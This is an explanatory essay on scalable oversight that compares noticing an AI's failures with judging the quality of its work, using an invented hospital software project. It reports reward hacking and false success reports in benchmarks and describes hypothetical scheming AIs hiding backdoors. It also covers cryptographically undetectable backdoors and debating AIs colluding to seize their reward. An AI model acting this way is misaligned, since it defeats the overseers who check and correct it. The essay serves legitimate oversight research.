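# Noticing that an AI has gone wrong versus judging the quality of its work

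## The two tasks and why the difference matters

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system does and stopping or changing the system when it does the wrong thing. Most oversight today depends on a person, or a test used in place of one, being able to tell good work from bad. That gets harder as AI systems improve, because they take on work that even experts struggle to evaluate. Research on how to supervise such work is called scalable oversight. Some researchers hope that people will only have to notice when something has gone wrong, rather than judge how good an AI's work is, but it is not obvious that noticing is easier.

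Suppose a hospital group asks an AI to replace its software for prescriptions, appointments and billing. Three weeks later the AI delivers two million lines of working code. The hospital's staff don't have time to read it all, and because the AI is a better programmer than any of them, they wouldn't understand every part if they did. They still have to decide whether to switch the system on and, later, whether to leave it on.

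The hospital is invented, but many software teams are already in a similar position. Code review, in which a second engineer reads a change before it goes live, used to keep up with new code. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) attributes this to the fact that a senior engineer happened to read faster than a junior one could write. AI agents have ended that advantage. By June 2026, engineers at the AI company Anthropic were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote.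 *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that human bottlenecks later in the development process hold back much of what AI adds at the coding stage.

### Judging, noticing, diagnosing, correcting

The hospital's staff might do four different things with the new system, and ordinary speech tends to run them together.

Judging quality means examining a piece of work to decide how good it is, or which of two pieces is better. Here it would mean reading the code to decide whether the design is sound, or whether a rival supplier's is sounder. Noticing a failure means becoming aware, by any route and at any time, that something is wrong, without necessarily knowing what or why. A nurse who sees a discharged patient still listed in bed 12 has noticed a failure, and doesn't need to know how to program to do so. Diagnosis means finding the cause of a noticed failure,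 such as two parts of the system keeping separate copies of the ward list. Correction is whatever stops the failure, which could be repairing the code, returning to the old software, or retraining the AI that wrote the code.

Engineers who run large online services have long separated noticing a failure from diagnosing it. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's reliability handbook, says monitoring should answer two questions, what is broken and why. It also says the alerts that wake someone up should be simple and represent a clear failure. Engineers can look for the cause afterwards.

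Judging quality and noticing faults are also distinct tasks in ordinary code review. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects. The rest taught, shared context or suggested better approaches. Whether a system is clumsy or elegant doesn't determine whether it has faults, such as giving a child the wrong dose.

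People can correct a fault without diagnosing it. If the new software fails badly enough, the hospital can go back to the old software. But a correction that doesn't address the cause may remove only the symptom. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of AI agents that repair software failures, lists as one exploit an agent intentionally substituting a temporary recovery for a durable fix to pass the checks. If the hospital's AI had written a script to tidy the ward list every night, the nurse would have stopped seeing ghosts in bed 12, but the two lists would still have disagreed during the day.

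### Why judging matters now: graded work

People judge the quality of an AI's work to decide whether to accept it, and developers also use such judgments to train the AI. The model produces an output, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, contrasts the game of Go, where the rules supply an exact score, with summarising a text, where success depends partly on the reader. For tasks like summarising, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. The method works only while people can evaluate the outputs they are rating.

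If graders cannot see a certain kind of mistake, work that contains it scores as well as work that does not. If the flawed work is also easier to produce or sounds more confident, training will favour it, even if nobody intends this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that optimising for human approval concentrates errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

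*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes small-scale experiments in which RLHF made models' output more convincing to evaluators but barely more accurate. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right and ten minutes for a program. After RLHF, their approval rate rose by 6 or 9 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward used in training, and by 14 on the programs. With one of the rewards, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick and invent evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable code that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

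The models were small and the evaluators were hurried, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a hospital with months for testing. The mechanism still applies to the hospital, which has two million lines to review.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used to train or test an AI without doing the intended task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, defines it in much the same way. The hospital's AI would be reward hacking if it recognised the made-up patients in the acceptance tests and stored the right answers for them. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports a similar case. One model wrote special shortcuts for the public functions in a programming-language task, and hidden checks exposed them.

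How often this happens depends so much on the task that averaging the rates would mean little. In *OWE-Bench*, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an attempt, and the worst model's rate was 5.3%. Bowkis and colleagues cite far higher figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight models on twenty tasks, found that more of the models tended to make attempts on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. It also found that recent Claude models no longer showed the behaviour early users had reported. The hospital's main concern is probably the difficulty of the job, since it is asking for work at the edge of what anyone can do.

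Scheming is more serious. An AI schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. (Some writers use the word only for an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later.) An AI can reward hack without scheming, as a student can copy one answer without any larger plan. A scheming AI might build the hospital an excellent system with one hidden way back into its network, and the system's quality would help hide it. Carlsmith observes in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that the possibility of scheming raises the standard any evaluation has to meet, because the evaluation must hold up against a wider range of threats.

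### Corrigibility and the hope attached to it

An AI is corrigible if it accepts and assists correction, shutdown and retraining by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the idea, sets four minimum requirements. The AI must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. A working off-switch is therefore only part of corrigibility, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accordingly separates the other requirements from shutdown.

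An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it if nobody changes the goal, so the agent has a reason to resist changes to it. Hudson (2025) adds in *Corrigibility Transformation* that partly learned goals often create the same incentive, so an AI could start resisting before training has finished.

The hope is that people overseeing a corrigible AI would need only to notice failures and correct them, with the AI's help. They would not have to get its goals right at the first attempt or be able to judge all of its work. Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, wanted roughly this from such systems. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, similarly argues for human oversight partly because training may go wrong and people should be able to limit the damage and change course.

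A corrigible AI accepts correction, and it helps people notice faults by honestly reporting the ones it knows about. But it can't report faults it is unaware of, and Anthropic grants that a model may come out of training with mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. The hospital's AI might be willing to fix the dosage module but not know that it needs fixing, so somebody else would have to notice the fault.

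### Three routes to noticing

Before using the system, the staff can inspect it by reading parts of the code, running tests and having another AI look for faults. Inspection is the method closest to judging quality, and it has the same weakness. Wen's evaluators were inspecting work that training had shaped to get past them. Osmani reports that Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that an AI reviewer checking each change would have stopped about a third of the responsible bugs before release. Osmani guesses that people missed the bugs because "code that fails in production often looks fine in the diff", the list of changed lines that a reviewer reads.

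People can also watch the AI at work and look for odd behaviour. If the hospital's AI searches for the file that holds the test answers, or asks for a password it has no use for, a supervisor can become suspicious without understanding the finished code. Carlsmith draws a related distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, and describes an arrangement in which people follow automated research as it proceeds and step in only if they identify a problem. The benchmarks already work a little like this. In *OWE-Bench*, AI reviewers read every trial for signs of cheating, and people checked each counted finding by hand. *Incident-Arena* has an AI judge give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, and at least 0.85 as an exploit. Watching the AI may not reveal an honest mistake, however, because such a mistake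 involves no odd behaviour.

People can also notice a failure through its consequences once the system is live, as when a patient gets two bills for one operation or a pharmacist rings the ward about a strange dose. Many of those who notice will be outsiders, who often know things the hospital's programmers don't, such as whether the operation took place. They don't need to understand the software to complain, but somebody has to experience the failure first. Osmani argues that how quickly an industry can stop reading its code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo failures that the checks miss. A hospital can refund a double bill, but the harm from some overdoses is irreversible.

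### Misses, false alarms and silent errors

Any of these routes can go wrong in two directions, by letting a fault through or by raising an alarm over sound work.

| | The checker flags it | The checker does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **The item is flawed** | Caught. The catch rate (or recall) is the share of flawed items that land here. | Missed |
| **The item is sound** | False alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that land here. | Rightly passed |

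Neither rate means much without the other, since a checker that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. Suppose the hospital's system has 1,000 modules, 20 of them flawed, and a checker has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 16 flawed modules and 98 sound ones, so about six alarms in seven are false, and staff who have investigated a few dozen false alarms may stop checking them. Watching behaviour can also produce false alarms. In *Coding or Cheating?* one task triggered a package-scanning pattern for every model, and on reflection the behaviour looked more like ordinary engineering than cheating.

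Terms vary between papers. Wen and colleagues call an evaluator's approval of a wrong answer a "false positive", which is listed in the table as a miss. In the table's terms, their evaluators' catch rate on wrong answers fell from 59% to 35%.

A silent error produces no sign that its users would recognise before it does its damage. An inspector may also miss errors that are not silent, such as a fault that crashes the booking page on the first Monday morning, when everyone will notice it. But if a module rounds doses down slightly for very small infants, the infants recover a little more slowly and their doctors attribute this to the illness. Whether an error is silent also depends on who is looking. A pharmacist who recalculates doses by hand would find this one in a day. A hospital that counts its failures from complaints will overestimate its catch rate, because it leaves out the errors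 nobody recognised. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors, so that they know how many there were to find.

Whether noticing a problem is easier than judging the work depends on the problem. Noticing is far easier with the double bill, because the patient spots it within the month and needs no training. Noticing the rounded dose could take years of records and a statistician, and carefully reading that one module might have taken less effort. If the AI has built a backdoor into the network and intends to keep it hidden, it will have chosen a flaw that looks normal on inspection and done nothing visibly odd while working, and nobody will have anything to complain about until it uses the backdoor.

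## Theory: finding one flaw and showing there is none

A pharmacist who finds one wrong dose has shown that the hospital's dosage module is faulty. One correct dose can't show that the module is sound, because a sound module has to be right for every patient the hospital might treat. *The verification asymmetry* (Saghir, 2026) draws the same contrast in computer security: an attacker can prove that a bug exists with one example, but no single example can show a defender that all the bugs are gone. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve problems, makes the contrast exact.

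### P, NP and co-NP

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions about inputs of any length. For example, does a list of n appointments contain two in the same room at the same time? A computer can answer this by comparing every pair, which takes roughly n² steps. P is the class of questions that some algorithm always answers in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Other methods take exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

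NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Suppose the question is whether any rota for next month respects every nurse's limits on nights, weekends and leave. If the answer is yes, a working rota is the certificate, and a clerk can check it line by line. Finding that rota may take far longer, because the number of possible rotas grows exponentially with the number of nurses. If no rota works, there may be no short proof of that.

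In co-NP, every "no" has a short certificate. The question "Do all possible rotas break somebody's limits?" is in co-NP, because one working rota proves that the answer is no. P, the class of questions a computer can answer quickly, lies inside both NP and co-NP, because those questions don't need a certificate.

Now suppose the dosage module reads a patient's details as a string of bits, and the hospital has a trusted rule that gives the right dose for any patient. Deciding whether the module and the rule disagree about at least one patient is a problem in NP, and any such patient is a certificate. The complementary problem, deciding whether they agree about every patient, is in co-NP. Finding out whether there is a disagreement is NP-complete for modules in general, so an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

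Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, and most also believe the stronger claim that NP ≠ co-NP, which implies the first. As of December 2026, nobody has proved either. If P = NP, a computer could efficiently find the module's faulty input or establish that it had none. If NP ≠ co-NP, some sound modules have no short certificate of soundness in any proof system. Both conjectures are about the hardest cases, and programs called SAT solvers settle many large cases that arise in practice.

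The theoretical case for noticing failures over certifying that there are none is that noticing takes only one instance, and anyone who has that instance can easily convince others. Judging quality can require more than either. If the hospital wants to know exactly how many possible patients would get a wrong dose, it has a counting problem, of a kind that theorists place in a class called #P and believe to be even harder than NP.

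### A flaw that is easy to show may be hard to find

The definition of NP limits how hard a certificate is to check, but not how hard it is to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible.

Flaws, too, can be hard to find but easy to check once someone points them out. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. Then Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method failed. Any mathematician could follow the counterexample, and the proof had been open to inspection the whole time. Some bugs in widely used software have gone unnoticed for even longer.

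The simplest way to look for a flaw is to try inputs at random. If a fault affects a fraction p of inputs, each random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the fault at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one input in a million, this gives:

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the fault |
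|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 95.0% |

So a hospital that tested the module on 10,000 random prescriptions would almost certainly miss the fault. If it then wrote 10,000 real prescriptions a day, the fault would harm a patient about once every hundred days.

By the same arithmetic, n random tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that bound is 300 in a million, which is 300 times the rate in the example. Even that bound holds only if the test patients resemble real ones and somebody knows the right dose for each.

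Testers do much better if they know where to look. If a fault affects only infants under one kilogram, a tester who suspects very small infants will find it at the first attempt. Someone who wants to hide a fault can make it much harder to find. Suppose a backdoor opens only for one 64-bit password. At a million random guesses a second, a tester would need about 1.75 million years for a 95% chance of finding the password, although the person who planted the backdoor could demonstrate it at once.

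### Christiano and Wentworth on whether checking is easier

People disagree about how far these facts apply to real work. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, argued that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano pointed out that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. He added that testing whether quantum mechanics fits the known experiments is easier than inventing it, and that people who can test a new chip can tell whether it works even if they could never build one.

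He qualified some of his examples. He thought checking software was easier than writing it if the checker could use the program and had a clear explanation of it and good tests. He also granted that judging a machine-learning paper often requires things that aren't in the paper, such as the code or an independent replication.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks such examples are a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he notes that people often support the intuition with P ≠ NP, but that NP by definition consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore amounts to the claim that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. He suspects that everyday examples are biased in the same way, because people tend to outsource work whose results they can check.

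His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but checking whether a given program halts is, in general, impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do it for every program.

The example proves less than it seems to, because the impossibility result only rules out a single method that works for every program. A program with no loops or recursive calls, for instance, plainly halts. Wentworth also uses "generation" in an unusual sense. In complexity theory it means finding a solution to a problem someone else has set, whereas Wentworth's programmer chooses which program to write. A commenter offered a cleaner example of the same kind. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. That person could ask for the factors,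 though, just as one could ask the programmer for a proof that the program halts.

A similar confusion arose over *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. It argues from computability theory that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will never act unsafely. According to press summaries, the paper rules out designing complex AI systems without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects that if this were right, the well-established field of formal verification would be hopeless too. Because the theorem is about arbitrary programs, it doesn't prevent engineers from building programs they can check.

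In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Christiano answered that a person who delegates work can refuse doubtful cases. Suppose a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. Settling whether it qualifies would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if it's unclear whether a program halts, the customer can ask for one that obviously does.

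Wentworth replied that this works only if the customer can tell which cases are doubtful. An adversary searches for work that looks fine but isn't, so the customer never thinks to send it back. He also argued that checking is hard whenever the checker must rule out every failure. Reviewing papers seems easier than writing them because reviewers are not expected to catch everything. He thought that if missing an error carried a death sentence, hardly anybody would feel competent to review.

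Christiano answered that under the same penalty for including an error, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching a fraud would be enough for delegation to an AI. Finding a security hole in code is extremely hard, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out is usually easy. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that people struggle to recognise even after someone has explained it. He had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that misbehave, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once they knew where to look.

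Wentworth doubted that the lack of such examples meant much, since people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people can't always confirm a flaw that one lawyer exposes in another's case. Another commenter replied that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as ignoring the official criteria. Christiano proposed more direct tests, such as looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

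Christiano has the stronger argument about showing a flaw, at least in software, where running the attack shows whether the flaw is real. Wentworth's objection applies to finding one. Another commenter raised a problem that remains. However many times an AI points out a fault and people repair it, they never gain enough reason to trust the AI when it reports that no faults are left.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) discusses flaws in ordinary goods rather than deliberate deception. Wentworth thinks most of the things in his house have flaws that would be worth the cost of fixing. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to improve. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI. In the discussion, he adds that the cause of a failure can be hard to identify even in hindsight. If a hundred workers each make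 one part of a product and it fails, a worker who made a backup connector may never learn whether the connector caused the failure.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the replies to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that the essay attacks the wrong claim, because checking can be easier than producing without being easy. By his reasoning, a refrigerator with hidden defects is evidence against the claim that checking is easier only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing what is wrong with this one. Another commenter accused Wentworth of shifting from saying that some properties are hard to verify to saying that most of the important ones are. Wentworth denied making the larger claim and said that his argument about AI doesn't need it. If people's survival depends on an AI having even one property that is hard to verify, that is enough to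 block them from handing over the work of aligning that AI.

One of Wentworth's examples shows the difference between noticing a problem and judging quality. He has often sat at a desk until his neck hurt and only then worked out that the screen was at the wrong angle. When he bought the desk, he didn't know to check for this. The pain made the failure obvious, though finding its cause took some thought. Noticing late is good enough for a sore neck, but it would not be for the property Wentworth worries about.

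The difficulty of checking also varies from one property to another within the same piece of work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Wei ranks tasks by how hard they are to check compared with doing them. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence to propose but would take years to test. Wei puts a website like Instagram at the easy end because any layperson can quickly see whether it works. But a layperson can see only that the pages load, and would be unlikely to discover that one user in a million can open a stranger's private photographs.

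### When a machine can check the proof

People can move a task along Wei's scale by doing some of the work in advance. Wei mentions answer keys for mathematics problems and test cases for code. A formal proof goes further than test cases because it can cover every input at once.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes each step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the ones before it. The program stops at the first step that doesn't follow, so it doesn't have to search for flaws. Checking takes almost no effort compared with writing, and because it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why, this holds even when the author is an AI that nobody trusts. Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025) lists the soundness of a human-written proof among things that are hard to verify, and suggests asking a language model to write its proof in Lean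 so that a machine can check it.

The classification of the finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the proof in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

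This is possible even if NP ≠ co-NP. That conjecture implies that some true universal claims lack short proofs, but many useful ones have them, and engineers can choose designs whose properties are easy to prove. The hospital would ask the AI for the dosage module and a proof that the module always follows the trusted rule, and would refuse any module without one.

Someone would still have to check that the proof proves the right statement. A mathematician can read the statement of the classification theorem and its definitions without reading the 15,000 pages, but software rarely has such a short specification. In the discussion of his 2024 essay, Wentworth argues that formally specifying what a program should do usually takes at least as much work as writing the program. A proof may not help at all when the difficulty is in people's own goals. If an AI gave Wentworth a proof that a certain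 refrigerator best served his long-term values, he couldn't tell whether it assumed the right things about those values.

Suppose the hospital has a correct proof that its dosing module never exceeds the safe limit per kilogram, and a clinic sends in a child's weight in pounds. The module treats the number as kilograms, so the child gets more than twice the intended dose, even though the proof still holds for the number the module received. With a proof, reviewers have to judge the specification instead of the code. The specification is shorter, but it can be wrong even when every step of the proof is correct.

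Many AI systems also lack the structure that proofs need. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls verification an important part of the safety portfolio but doubts that explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People will therefore keep using learned systems for some tasks and need other ways to handle the risks.

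### Faults that no efficient test can find

A proof checker rejects any proof with a flawed step. By contrast, someone can plant faults in a machine learning model that they can demonstrate in a moment but nobody else can feasibly find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that such faults exist.

In a hypothetical case, a client pays a company to train a classifier, such as one that decides whether to grant loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

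Their first theorem concerns a client who can submit inputs and see outputs. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that secure digital signatures exist. Under that assumption, a dishonest company can make a backdoored version of any classifier so that a polynomial-time tester has at most a negligible chance of finding an input on which the two versions differ, even with the honest version for comparison. Measured accuracy will be the same for both, however many tests the client can feasibly run.

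A second theorem covers a client who can read every number inside the classifier and all the training data. For a simple learning method called random Fourier features, the company can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one. The proof needs a different assumption, that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers have linked its difficulty to that of long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

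Nobody has proved either assumption, and a proof of either would also show that P ≠ NP. No published attack has broken either one. The restriction to efficient testers matters because a tester with unlimited time could find the first kind of backdoor by trying every possible input.

The results cover less than the paper's title may suggest. The first theorem applies to every classifier, but it shows only that a backdoor can be hidden from testers who cannot look inside the model. The second lets testers look inside, but it covers simple learning methods and does not extend to the way companies train today's large language models. Neither theorem implies that an AI would manage to hide a fault this well. Still, they show that even extensive testing, whether by humans or AIs, is not guaranteed to expose a backdoor.

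People can sometimes correct a failure in an AI without noticing it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show that, for some restricted kinds of function, a client can remove a backdoor's effect without ever finding out whether there was one.

### A second AI that points out flaws

Most faults are not cryptographic, and they are hard to find mainly because searching takes so much work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving that work to a second AI. Two AI systems take turns arguing about a question in front of a human judge, and each gets a reward only if the judge sides with it. If one system argues that the dosage module is sound, the other can win by giving one example of a patient who would get the wrong dose. The judge then has to check only that case instead of searching two million lines of code.

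Debate also gives the judge some reason to think the module is sound when a capable critic with every incentive to find a fault reports none. The strength of that reason depends on how good the critic is at finding faults, and in experiments AI checkers still miss many.

The 2018 paper states the gain in terms of complexity classes. A judge limited to polynomial-time checking can settle questions in NP with the help of one untrusted adviser. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of questions a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, and theorists believe it is larger than either, though this too is unproved.

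The extra power comes from the debaters taking turns. When one debater makes a complicated claim, the other picks the part it disputes, and the first defends that part with smaller claims. They repeat this until they disagree about something the judge can check directly. A false claim must have a false part, and a perfect opponent will always pick it.

The paper also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the true digit and another for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the six pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them.

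Real debaters don't play perfectly, and Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe a serious consequence in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can make a long argument in which every step looks plausible but one is wrong, and the dishonest debater doesn't need to know which. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

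For example, suppose a debater claims that a certain 1,000-digit number is prime, and argues that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. When asked to defend either half, the debater splits it in two and makes the same argument again. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the opponent can know that the claim is false. But to win, the opponent must keep choosing a half that contains a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. A judge who cannot follow the test sees one side present a tidy argument and the other insist that it contains an error somewhere. The judge would see the same thing if the number were prime and the opponent were bluffing.

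An obfuscated argument removes much of the advantage of noticing a flaw, because the honest debater can tell that something is wrong but cannot point to the bad step that would convince anyone else. If one of the argument's thousand steps is bad and the judge checks one at random, the chance of finding it is one in a thousand.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address part of this difficulty in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and does not have to say which one is false. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim.

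This helps because the estimator can doubt a conclusion without identifying a faulty step. If an argument needs all of its thousand steps to be true, an estimator who gives each step a 99.9% chance and treats them as independent gives only a 37% chance that they all hold. A prover who doesn't know where the error is will have trouble showing that any particular estimate is wrong. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

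The main condition is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The thousand-step argument is far from stable, since raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 100% raises that of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. An honest prover with a correct but fragile argument may therefore lose. The prover would need a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, perhaps one with several independent lines of support, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists. Long mathematical proofs are often fragile in this way, but a proof assistant can check them. A long argument for a research strategy may be just as fragile, and it usually has no formal statement that a machine could check.

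## Theory: learning from consequences

A marketing plan has no formal statement that a machine could check, and two experts may disagree about whether it is good. The company can still find out by carrying out the plan and counting its new customers. Overseers might hope to handle an AI's work the same way, by using it and correcting whatever goes wrong.

### Waiting to see what happens

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, made this case in reply to Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research. Carlsmith had argued that difficulty evaluating work would hold back automation in many fields, including product design, business strategy and the search for cancer treatments. He took some comfort from this because it would give companies strong reasons to solve the problem.

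In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Byrnes objected that such trouble is the exception. Carlsmith had cited reward hacking, such as a model deleting a programmer's tests instead of fixing the code. Byrnes replied that people complain about such code because it doesn't work, which they discover by using it. A company that hires a bad head of marketing will eventually notice that it isn't getting new customers, and one that hires a bad technology chief will notice that its website is down.

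Carlsmith had anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that even if a business strategy eventually shows a profit or a loss, training an AI on such results is slow and the results are scarce, because a developer who has to wait five years for each one can't collect a million of them. Byrnes thinks this view of how an AI could learn is too narrow. People got to the moon by wanting to get there and planning how to do it, without practising the trip thousands of times. An AI that can pursue long-term goals could do the same if it expected a reward at the end.

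*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) describes an owner who trains an AI to want a person to press a certain button. The owner gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if the money grows to $1 billion. The owner withdraws the billion and waits another year before pressing. Nobody has to understand the AI's business decisions, but lawyers and accountants use that year to look for crimes and other trickery, and the police or an angry public may raise problems they missed. The owner decides what counts as trickery, and the AI can ask in advance about doubtful cases.

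Byrnes assumes that the AI can't yet steal the button, manipulate its owner or copy itself across the internet. He grants that an AI able to earn a billion dollars by itself could probably do some of these things, but says his argument also works with a smaller project, such as a successful app. He calls the arrangement a terrible plan for aligning AI, because a sufficiently capable AI would take the button and get rid of anyone who might interfere.

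The example shows that an owner who cannot judge a business strategy can still check whether it made a billion dollars. It is less convincing about harm, because an AI whose only goal is to get the button pressed has a reason to avoid harms that people will discover within the year, but not harms that take longer to appear. If its best-selling headphones damaged people's hearing over a decade, the accountants would find nothing wrong, and the owner would press the button.

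Byrnes grants two exceptions, which are alignment research and work like designing a bridge, where failure is far off and catastrophic. If the owner promised to press the button for a good alignment plan, the AI would aim for a plan that convinced the owner, and leading researchers already disagree about which plans would work. Byrnes considers having two copies of the AI debate the plan, but he expects them to cooperate in taking control of their buttons, since both would gain.

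Carlsmith makes a similar exception. If reward hacking ruins an attempt to build a more capable AI, the developers lose some time and try again, but if it puts a flaw into the argument that an AI is safe to deploy, they may not get another try. A commenter added, and Carlsmith broadly agreed, that developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue, or by the output of chips and electricity, while people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement. Bowkis and colleagues note that, in practice, developers can't safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does.

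So Byrnes and Carlsmith agree about alignment, but they disagree about how much other work is like the website, which fails visibly, and how much is like the bridge.

### Before use, after use or never

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods. A buyer can determine the whole value and cost of a search good before paying for it (Market Subwiki, *Search good*), but has to try an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, to judge it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers can't evaluate even in normal use. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers the same way whether or not the appendix was diseased, so they never learn from experience whether the operation was necessary.

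The same product can have qualities of all three kinds, and the hospital's new software does:

| When the quality shows | In the hospital's software | In other AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The layout of the screens | A logo, or a proof that a machine can check |
| After use | Whether the booking page survives a Monday morning | A marketing plan, or a recipe |
| Not in normal use | Whether the network has a backdoor, or infants get slightly too little of a drug | Advice on how to live longer |

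Byrnes's argument works for the second row. In the third row, people can use the work for years without learning whether it was good.

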